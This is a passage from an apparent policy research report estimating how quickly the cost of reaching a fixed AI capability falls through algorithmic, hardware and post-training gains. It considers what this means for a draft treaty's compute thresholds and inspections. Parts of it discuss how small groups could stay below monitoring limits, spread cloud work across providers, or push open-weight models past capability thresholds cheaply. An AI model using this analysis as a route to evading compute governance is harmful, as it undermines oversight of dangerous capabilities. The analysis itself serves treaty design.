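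Tuning models to benchmarks makes progress look too fast, because a cheap model can match an older one on the test and still be worse at real work. Ho would lower the estimates only slightly for this, since models generalise to some extent. A treaty inspector should probably worry about it more, because the treaty's danger threshold concerns real abilities, and a small model that has caught up on a test may not have crossed it.

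The estimated rate also depends on the capability level chosen and on which developers are included. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, progress shared across the field comes to about 3.5-fold a year. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score fell at least sixfold a year. Including small developers raises this to around 60-fold, but for a score that was already easy in early 2023. Shared progress on a test of difficult mathematics was about 1.5 times as large as on the general test.

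Most of the equations also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this model misspecified, because experiments suggest that much of the past gain came from methods that save a larger proportion in large runs.

Newer work has not narrowed the range. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its research, shows no estimate of the rate later than Ho's, and Barnett was still citing 3-fold to 60-fold in August 2026. In October, Tadepalli (2026) estimated 2.5-fold a year in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. That figure pools four older estimates and gives most weight to the cost of running models. The main one comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which divided hardware improvement out of the falling price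 of using open-weight models and found that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score fell about 3.2-fold a year. The compute needed for training can fall faster than that, so Tadepalli's estimate is only weak evidence against Ho's.

For a capability that already exists, a tenfold fall each year seems a reasonable central guess, and a threefold fall a cautious one. The evidence for a 60-fold fall comes mostly from short periods or low scores.

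### The price of compute

Hardware estimates vary much less. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the performance that a dollar of chip spending buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 1.5-fold a year for the past six decades. A comparison of individual chips gives a similar result: Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance, or some 37 times as much per dollar.

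Performance per dollar has improved unevenly. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An inspectorate that planned around a smooth trend could find that hardware alone had halved the cost of crossing a threshold within a year or so.

The supply of AI computing power is growing faster than its price is falling. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If a fixed capability also needs only a third as much compute as the year before, the chips sold in a quarter could support about 7.5 times as many training runs at that level as those sold in the same quarter a year earlier.

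Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 cost $73 for 24 chip-hours, which suggests that small developers paid roughly $3 an hour to rent a chip in January 2026. Rents may fall more slowly than chips improve because they also depend on demand. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand still exceeds supply and that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Renters might therefore see less than the 1.49-fold yearly gain.

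If renters get the full gain, the dollar cost of a fixed capability falls about 4.5-fold a year when the required compute falls threefold a year, 15-fold when it falls tenfold, and 89-fold when it falls sixtyfold. The earlier illustration, which started with five organisations able to pay, used 3.9-fold. Even with *a* = 0.5, the slower-growing case in that illustration, the five would become about 47 after three years at 4.5-fold and about 290 at 15-fold. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore affects the size of the workforce far more than uncertainty about chips does.

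### What the range means for sixteen chips

A group with sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, would need about 20 years to train a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. This assumes that each chip achieves half of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second that an H100 can perform with 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), for a total of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. Renting the same amount of chip time at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $8.3 million.

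The table shows the time and cost of reaching the same capability three years later. The time is for the same sixteen H100s, and the cost is based on rents falling in line with chip performance per dollar.

| Yearly fall in required compute | FLOP needed after three years | Time on sixteen H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 15 years | $1.9 million |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9 months | $93,000 |
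| 10-fold | 10²² | 1 week | $2,500 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 48 minutes | $12 |

At 1.1-fold, the group is no threat for many years. At threefold, it needs a machine that runs reliably for nine months, during which somebody might notice the project or tell others about it. At tenfold, it could finish between two inspections and, if the first attempt failed, try again the following week.

The extrapolation has probably broken down by the last row. Forty-eight minutes on sixteen chips is about 13 chip-hours, roughly half the 24 that Karpathy needed in early 2026 to beat the score of GPT-2, a 2019 model. It would be very strange if someone could match a 10²⁵-FLOP model with so little chip time three years from now.

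A 60-fold annual fall sustained for three years would total 216,000-fold, far more than even the 8,000-fold fall in the data of Mertens and colleagues. Scher's three longest lines show total falls of between about 150-fold and 800-fold over roughly two and a half years, and the steeper lines mostly cover less than a year. A newcomer can save a great deal by distilling from a stronger model, but cannot repeat that saving every year. If some methods help only in large runs, their benefit shrinks as runs get smaller.

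The tenfold row is harder to dismiss. It requires a total fall of 1,000-fold in three years, and the longest of Scher's lines already shows a fall almost as large in less time. However, that line is for a low score and probably starts too high.

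## Controlled training experiments: how much of the saving reaches small developers

The estimates so far compare existing models, which differ in data, developer and purpose as well as release date. Experimenters can avoid this problem by training the models themselves. They fix the hardware and a target, such as a certain prediction error, then train one model with an old method and one with a new method. If the old method needs *C* FLOP to reach the target and the new one needs *C*/*f*, the compute-equivalent gain is *f*. Training is expensive, so nearly all such experiments use tiny models. They are therefore a poor guide to gains at the frontier, but they show how much a better method helps someone with very little compute.

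### A gain that grows with the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues inferred for 2012 to 2023. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip.

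Gundlach and colleagues began by swapping modern features of a small Transformer for older ones, one at a time. No single feature cut compute by as much as fourfold, and most saved very little. Multiplying the separate savings from four refinements to the original Transformer gives a 3.4-fold saving, but the four together saved 1.3-fold. The researchers suspect that an old part does more damage in a modern design than in the design it came from. If so, multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will overstate progress.

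The switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers mattered much more, and the compute saving grew with the size of the run. According to Epoch AI, it was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. In the fitted curves, error above the floor is proportional to *C* to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, where *C* is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with *C* FLOP, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to *C* to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39, so the saving grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

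Extended to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the curves imply a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The move to early Transformers contributes a factor of 846. "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text, contributes a further factor of nearly 10. Together, these two changes account for 91% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

### Testing the extrapolation

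The Transformer runs stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP covers five orders of magnitude. An LSTM would need about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10²³ FLOP. That is some ten orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run in the experiment, so nobody is likely to test the estimate directly.

Small changes in slope have large effects when extrapolated this far. A later version of the paper lowers the estimated total gain up to 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, while holding the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Varying the exponents alone gave a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but that test is too harsh because it also changes the predictions at scales where they have measurements.

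The comparison may also have put the LSTM at an unfair disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla part of the gain was calculated from published formulas rather than measured in training runs. Earlier experiments also disagree about whether a new architecture changes how quickly models improve with scale. In speech models, Transformers improved faster than LSTMs, but another comparison, which included a mixed LSTM-Transformer design, found little difference.

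Still, other evidence suggests that some gains grow with scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any size together cut compute requirements 3.5-fold, whereas published estimates for methods that need large runs range from 10-fold to 50-fold or more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives another example, the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each word. Gundlach and his co-authors had counted it as a constant twofold gain. Of two other papers, one estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. They disagree about the size, but both find that the gain increases with compute.

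So the direction of the result is believable, while the figure of 20,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### What this means for the access effect

The 20,000-fold saving is relative to an LSTM that nobody built. It doesn't mean that some capability once required 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and later required 10²³. The saving was much smaller for the capabilities LSTMs had reached, which took much smaller training runs. Even at the compute used for the first Transformer in 2017, the extrapolated gain is only about 91-fold. A headline rate based on ever-larger models therefore overstates how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls.

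If compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total efficiency gain shrinks from 21,400-fold to 155-fold. Forethought spreads this gain over 2017 to 2025, so that efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. Gundlach spreads it over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58-fold a year. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, which developers can make only once. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that other improvements to the learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

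If the compute a small developer needs fell by only 1.6-fold a year, the five organisations able to pay in the earlier illustration would become 45 after three years instead of 297 with *a* = 1, and 15 instead of 39 with *a* = 0.5. A group with sixteen H100s would need almost five years, rather than nine months, to train a model to a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today.

Forethought concludes that if most gains need larger runs, a firm cap on training compute would stay effective longer on its own, making the draft treaty's ban on research less necessary. But where governments let compute grow, restricting research would work less well than they might hope. For example, at today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would notice.

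A developer can be small by industry standards and still be large enough to benefit from most of the scale-dependent methods found so far, which complicates applying these results to a treaty. Sixteen H100s can perform 10¹⁸ FLOP in about a minute and about 10²² FLOP in a week. On the fitted slope, the gain over an LSTM at 10²² FLOP is about 35 times the gain at 10¹⁸ and still about a sixth of the gain at 10²⁴.

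DeepSeek is an example at a larger scale. Its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. DeepSeek had enough hardware to use them, but a developer with sixteen of the same chips would have needed about 20 years to complete the run.

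Scale may matter more for discovering a method than for using it. Tom Davidson, whom Josephson cites, objects that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which independent researchers can't match. This would give the large companies a head start with new methods, but a group with far fewer chips can copy a method once a company publishes it or an employee takes it elsewhere.

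### Better data may favour the small

None of Gundlach's experiments changed the training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress, and better data might help small developers more than large ones.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment that paired model recipes with public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The test was ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both together cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total.

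Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because the model has little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model can learn from nearly all the text, and aggressive filtering may even harm it by making it train on the same text many times. Small developers can download the filtered collections used in the experiment instead of doing the filtering themselves. Distillation also helps them, because someone else has already paid to train the teacher model.

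The gains from free data are limited. Most of the newer collections are subsets of the same web crawl, and a fixed stock of text can't be filtered forever. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data that they don't share. How well a dataset performs also depends on the test. The Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions. Quite different data might be better for reaching a capability threshold in, say, advanced software engineering.

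The measured rate at this scale is about half the usual threefold estimate, even with public data. A developer who has a very small budget and doesn't use distillation therefore probably gains more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

### Retraining GPT-2, 2019 to 2026

GPT-2 allows a check over a longer period because enthusiasts have kept trying to match it. Karpathy's nanochat project aims to beat the score of the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The 2019 figures below are Karpathy's, as quoted by Willison. When nanochat first came out, Willison reported in *nanochat* that it needed about 12 hours on a machine renting for $24 an hour. The latest time is from Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*.

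| Run | Hardware | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| nanochat, first release, 2025 | 8 H100s | 12 hours | $290 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| nanochat, latest record, 2026 | 8 H100s | 1.65 hours | $40 |

The cost has fallen about 1,100-fold in seven years, or 2.7-fold a year. OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 had six authors. Karpathy did the January run alone, though he used many improvements that others had published. The changes behind the latest record came from an AI agent that he had set to experiment on smaller models.

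Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold drop up to January came from a 6-fold gain in hardware, 5-fold in learning algorithms, 2.5-fold in fitting the software to the machine and 8-fold in data. These are rough guesses, and Byrnes disclaims any expertise in training language models. By these guesses, the factors other than hardware together improved about 1.9-fold a year.

Many of the improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to a set prediction error as fast as possible, using fixed data and eight H100s. The target corresponds to the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, so the times are not comparable with nanochat's. The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. By March 2026 the record was 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from the company Recursive reached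 77.34 seconds in June. At $24 an hour, that run costs about 50 cents.

The 31-fold improvement up to March took less than two years, a rate of more than sixfold a year, but much of it came from catching up with existing techniques. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques imported from papers or software libraries, a factor of 3 to adaptations of existing ideas and only a factor of 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest. Contestants with access to the published literature could therefore get about a 20-fold saving without inventing anything.

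Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, treats the contest as a record of progress since 2019 and estimates a gain of 1.61-fold a year, excluding gains from data. Gundlach admits that the close match with the 1.58-fold from the controlled experiments looks suspicious. From 2019 to 2023, the period both cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85-fold and the contest 6.77-fold, so the experiments probably missed some improvements. Counting gains from better data and better use of it would raise the contest's rate to about 2.2-fold a year.

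In a July follow-up, METR (2026) counted only 38 contributors to these savings, ten of whom accounted for 90% of the speedup. It estimated their combined effort at 1,650 hours, less than a year's work for one person. The estimate excludes most of the research they borrowed and any attempts by people who never set a record. Two prolific contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute. They said that others mostly worked on a single H100 or a free notebook service.

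An inspectorate that registered all 38 would still miss everyone else who can follow the published instructions and pay for the machine.

It is less clear how far the series applies to a much larger threshold. The latest nanochat run used at most about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 20,000 times below the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. It fits on one machine, so it doesn't require coordinating thousands of chips. Some of the speedrun's tricks work only at one model size, and its founder doesn't expect all of them to scale. But the gains were similar for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Muon, a training method invented in the contest, is now used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

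The target is also narrow. Nanochat's educational training text may suit the tests Karpathy uses to compare the model with GPT-2, and a model with the same score could be worse at other things. More importantly, GPT-2 is harmless, so people could publish every improvement and build on one another's work. Under a research ban they could not do this openly, and a covert group would have to find the later savings itself or get them from someone who had found them.

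## Low-budget experiments in post-training, distillation and longer inference

A covert group can avoid most of this work if someone has published a strong model. The group can improve that model through post-training and let it compute for longer on each task, without a large cluster or the specialists to run one.

The experiments below involve mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers.

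### Learning from worked answers

The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers word by word. In distillation, a teacher model writes those answers. The work requires someone who can run standard training software and, above all, someone who can choose good examples.

One result from early 2025 shows how small such a project can be. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. A Google Gemini model wrote out its reasoning on 59,029 questions, and the researchers kept 1,000 that were hard, clean and varied. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, the number that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition for strong American high-school students, the model improved from 8 correct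 answers to 15.

At $3 per chip-hour, that run cost about $21, not counting the cost of generating Gemini's answers or running the experiments that led to the final choice of data. Picking 1,000 questions at random, or only for variety or length, gave much worse results, while training on all 59,029 gave no substantial improvement over the final 1,000. Only 54% of the chosen answers were correct, so the model was probably learning how to work through a problem rather than new mathematics. A model of the same size that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples solved 72.6% of the same problems, so more data can still help.

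Distillation also works for programming agents, which read and edit software over many steps. The usual approach is to plant bugs in a program and run tests to see whether the agent has fixed them. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) used a cheaper method. They pointed a teacher model at a random function in a real program, told it vaguely that something needed fixing, and recorded what it did. The teacher then described its change and tried to repeat it from the description alone. Comparing the two versions gave a rough check on quality, but sessions that failed it trained the student just as well.

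Shen and colleagues' student model, Qwen3-32B, improved from 24.4% to 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The teacher, GLM-4.6, scored 60.8%. The researchers note that student models seldom perform much better than their teachers.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning can train a model without a teacher. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely.

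Generating these attempts takes a lot of compute. In *PriFT* (2026), fine-tuning runs on small models took 4 to 8 chip-hours, while a short reinforcement-learning run on the same number of chips took about 28. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), reinforcement learning took 1,697 chip-hours and failed attempts took another 775, while all other training stages combined took 327. But a single server can be enough. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports runs of about three days on four H200 chips for agents with 8 billion parameters.

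Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, combined the two methods at Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company. They distilled several different solutions to each problem into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then used reinforcement learning, giving most weight to problems the model solved about half the time. The result, VibeThinker-1.5B, beat the original DeepSeek-R1 on three mathematics competitions, although R1 is over 400 times larger. Training cost $7,800, compared with $294,000 for R1's own post-training. DeepScaleR, an earlier project with a model of the same size, had cost $4,500.

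*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters trained to write mathematical proofs. It was first trained on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a model about 170 times its size, and then by reinforcement learning. Because a computer can't check a written proof as easily as a numerical answer, a second model graded each proof against a marking scheme. On one test of olympiad proofs, distillation accounted for nearly all of the improvement from training. On another, distillation added 14 points and reinforcement learning added nearly 12 more.

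Some reinforcement learning may be more expensive than it needs to be. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The top-ranked token had changed at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the original model was uncertain, and the new one was almost always among the original's top five. They then trained models directly at such positions, using the models' own right and wrong attempts at 50 problems. For Qwen2.5-32B, this cost $25 and raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 35.3% to 44.0%. A reinforcement learning run that they estimate cost $103,000 reached 43.6%.

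Those scores are low by 2026 standards. On a smaller model, a $6,300 reinforcement-learning run still did slightly better than the cheap method. So we can't learn much from the comparison about how the best models are made, but it suggests that a small group can get a modest improvement for almost no money.

| Model | Starting point | Training material | Chips or cost | Authors | Score before and after |
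|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (2025) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 answers from Gemini | 7 H100-hours, about $21 | 10 | AIME 2024: 26.7% to 50.0% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B (2025) | A 1.5-billion-parameter model | Distilled solutions, then reinforcement learning | 3,900 H800-hours, $7,800 | 10 | AIME 2025: 4.3% to 74.4% |
| SERA (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Coding sessions by GLM-4.6 | $2,000 to beat earlier fully open agents, about $9,000 to match a strong open-weight one | 5 | SWE-bench Verified: 24.4% to 49.5% |
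| QED-Nano (2026) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 7,500 proofs, then reinforcement learning | 11 multi-chip machines for reinforcement learning | 8 | IMO-ProofBench: 20.4% to 40.0% |
| ReasonMaxxer (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | The model's own attempts at 50 problems | $25 | 4 | Average of six mathematics tests: 35.3% to 44.0% |

### The people these projects need

Fine-tuning needs fewer specialists than reinforcement learning. The SERA team had one researcher, two engineers, two advisors and 32 chips, and Shen and colleagues chose supervised fine-tuning partly because a team that small would have struggled with anything else. The reinforcement-learning papers on programming agents that they give as examples had 9 to 15 authors. Reinforcement learning requires people to build safe environments where the agent can run code, and to coordinate the chips that generate attempts with the chips that update the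 model.

Experience matters too. After fine-tuning, QED-Nano often wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens without finishing a proof, and about 60% of its attempts overran the length limit when reinforcement learning began. The project's eight authors divided up the grading, training software, data and testing, and several had worked on the methods before.

The cost of a final run also excludes the search for settings. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a fully open model, describes running each stage of post-training several times because little theory exists to predict which settings will work. A newcomer can copy published settings, at least for the same base model.

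Hosted fine-tuning services, such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, remove some of the remaining engineering. The customer supplies the data or writes the training loop, and the provider runs the training on its own cluster. The customer no longer needs anyone who can split a model across chips or recover from a crash, but still needs somebody who can choose the data, write a reliable check and notice when the model is learning the wrong thing. AI agents now do some of this work too.

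Inspectors can also question the companies that run these services, because the companies know who their customers are. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates identity checks on cloud customers as feasible in the near term, but warns that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several. The s1 run took seven chip-hours, so it would hardly stand out in any provider's records. A group with its own chips could avoid cloud providers altogether.

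### Borrowed capability and narrow tests

These small teams got most of their models' ability from base models that others had pre-trained. Scaling down the estimate for the larger Qwen2.5-72B gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training s1's base model, assuming both were trained on the same amount of text. The s1 run added at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 150,000 times less. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the s1 result that the ability to reason was already latent in the pre-trained weights.

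*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning made models more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the original models solved more problems than the trained ones. The trained models produced good solutions more often but had lost some of the rarer ones.

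This can happen because a model that fails every attempt at a problem has no success to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this account of the standard method but argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model could do. So the limit probably applies to common training recipes and not to reinforcement learning in general.

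This objection is strong if we want to know who created a capability, but weaker if we want to know who can use it. An inspector who tried an open-weight model once per problem might find it safely below the threshold, and a small team could then bring out the hidden ability for a few thousand dollars. The base model's developers did the difficult part, but the team would still have added a model above the threshold.

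A better reason for doubt is that the results are narrow. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the year's strongest results for a very small model. The model has 3 billion parameters and scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion. In recent programming contests, 123 of its 128 first submissions passed, against 111 for Claude Opus 4.6, though it would be odd to conclude that VibeThinker-3B is the better programmer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require broad knowledge, it scored 70.2%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9%. Even Qwen3.5-4B, which is far weaker at mathematics, scored 76.2%.

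Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning on checkable problems fits into a small model, whereas broad knowledge takes many parameters. If they are right, low-budget post-training is a poor way to reach a threshold defined by general research ability. It is a better way to reach one defined by a single narrow skill, if the base model has the necessary knowledge and the team can check answers. But most real work has no answer key, and even a partial check of a long project may take weeks.

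### At the frontier, post-training is expensive

In September 2026, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* how they post-trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's open-weight model with 550 billion parameters, for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper has only six authors, but supervised fine-tuning used 512 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and reinforcement learning used 1,088. A large model takes more compute to run, and it has to write long proofs before anyone can judge them, so hundreds of chips are needed just to generate attempts.

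According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic also spend part of their data budgets on reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks. These environments let developers train abilities that free problem sets don't cover. To match a frontier model on many kinds of work, an outsider would need to build or buy a large collection of them.

A group can therefore use low-budget post-training to copy an ability from a published model or to bring out one that a base model nearly has. Extending the frontier through post-training may still take thousands of chips, even for a team that pays nothing for pre-training.

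### Crossing a threshold at running time

A group can also improve a model's results without training it. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A group with enough chips can therefore get reliable answers from a model that nearly always fails on a single attempt.

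When there is no program to check the answer, the model has to judge its own work. VibeThinker-3B can do this by generating 32 solutions, picking out five important claims in each, and trying to refute them. Each solution's weight is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so one failed claim out of five cuts the weight to about a third. The method then picks the answer with the highest total weight. This raised the model's AIME 2026 score to 97.1%, but its GPQA-Diamond score only to 72.9%, probably because thinking longer doesn't supply missing facts.

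QED-Nano gained more, with its score on IMO-ProofBench rising from 40.0% to 56.9% when it used about 22 times as many tokens. As *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) explains, the model writes a pool of proofs, repeatedly merges random groups of them into new proofs, and then compares the remaining proofs in pairs until one is left. If a treaty had set its threshold at 50%, the same weights would have been below it in ordinary use and above it with a larger inference budget.

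That budget is still small. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so QED-Nano's two million tokens per problem come to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, ignoring the extra computation that long texts require. Sixteen H100s could in theory do that in one second. Even at a thousandth of that speed, they would process more than 80 problems a day.

The Nemotron experiments allow a direct comparison between spending on chips and spending on training. Moshkov and colleagues tested three versions of the model on 30 difficult problems, worth 210 points in total, and let each version write, check and revise proofs for up to eight rounds.

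| Version | Accepted proofs, round 1 | Accepted proofs, round 8 | Best proof for every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| After reinforcement learning | 47 | 152 | 180 |

With enough rounds, the original model almost matched the fine-tuned version but stayed well behind the one trained by reinforcement learning. Part of the original model's increase from 34 to 145 comes from the scoring, which gave no points for a problem until the model accepted one of its own proofs.

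At the olympiad itself, a system combining all three versions scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It found the proofs it submitted within 1,464 chip-hours, and the whole run took about 4,800. The contest allowed nine hours over two days, so the team needed hundreds of chips at once. A group with no deadline could do the same work on sixteen of these chips in four to twelve days, or longer on H100s, which are slower, so a limit on chips delays such a group more than it stops it.

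More compute can't replace every kind of expertise. Doubling the number of first-round attempts from one version raised the total score only from 135 to 139, while using a similar amount of compute on attempts from a second, differently trained version raised it to 159. The model was also unreliable at grading proofs. The original version accepted about 32% of the wrong proofs in a test set. Requiring unanimous approval from both post-trained versions cut that to about 1%, but also rejected 81% of the correct proofs. At the olympiad, the system's own grading awarded points on two problems for which the official graders awarded very few.

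Longer thinking also stops helping eventually. When Muennighoff and colleagues forced s1 to continue whenever it would have stopped, its score rose from 15 correct answers to 17 and then levelled off, and forcing it too often sent it into loops. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning under a tight length limit can remove most of the benefit of longer thinking, and that forcing the trained model to write more doesn't restore it. A group that wants to combine low-budget training with long inference has to plan for both from the start.

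A capability threshold in a treaty is therefore incomplete unless it states how much computation the model may use during the test. In the *Budget Internalization* experiments, an untrained model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens often failed to finish its reasoning. Forcing it to answer before the limit raised its score on GPQA-Diamond by 56 percentage points. An inspector who tested only the default behaviour would have badly underestimated the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on pre-training but says international rules may later have to focus on post-training or inference.

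### What happens when a developer publishes the weights

In the illustration from the theory section, crossing the threshold cost $100 million and five organisations could afford it. Suppose a developer publishes a model just below the threshold, and $10,000 of post-training and extra running time is enough to get it across. The cost has then fallen 10,000-fold in a day, which would have taken almost seven years at the steady rate of 3.9-fold a year.

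With *a* = 0.5, the number of organisations able to pay rises from 5 to 500. If each needs a team of five, together they could employ 2,500 people. With *a* = 1, the formula gives 50,000 organisations, surely more than could find capable staff. The limit is then the number of people who can fine-tune a model or set up a long search, which is much larger than the number who could have pre-trained a model.

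The jump is this large only if the published model is close to the threshold. A model well above it would need no further training, so anyone able to run it would already have the capability. If the model is far below the threshold, a few thousand dollars won't be enough to reach it.

Open models are now strong enough for the near case to matter. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matches or exceeds leading proprietary models on long programming tasks, and that a heavily compressed version runs on a workstation. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so the workstation version may perform worse on those tasks than the full model.

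A model with published weights can also serve as a teacher for other models. The s1 team first distilled from Gemini, whose weights are secret. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the team later switched to answers from DeepSeek-R1 for an improved version, s1.1. SERA, QED-Nano and the fine-tuned Nemotron all learned from open-weight teachers. Google could have cut off the s1 team's access to Gemini, but nobody can withdraw a model that a team runs on its own machines.

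Rules based on training compute capture this change poorly because the later developers add so little compute of their own. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of checking whether someone has used fine-tuning or distillation to get around a compute threshold. Governments could prevent new jumps in the size of the capable workforce by forbidding further releases of strong models, but people would keep their copies of the models already published.

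## Counts of the organisations that have crossed fixed lines

The illustrations so far used invented numbers, but some real lines are old enough that we can count the organisations that have crossed them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model to cross two of these lines. The first is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is the earliest model on Epoch AI's list of those above that line. The second is a capability line set at GPT-4's own level of ability.

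The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so later models can be compared with GPT-4. The original GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. The last two rows below come from counting the developers in Epoch AI's published table, which runs to May 2026.

| Line | First across | Early followers | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | OpenAI, March 2023 | At least 6 developers by March 2024 | 13 developers in 4 countries by September 2025 |
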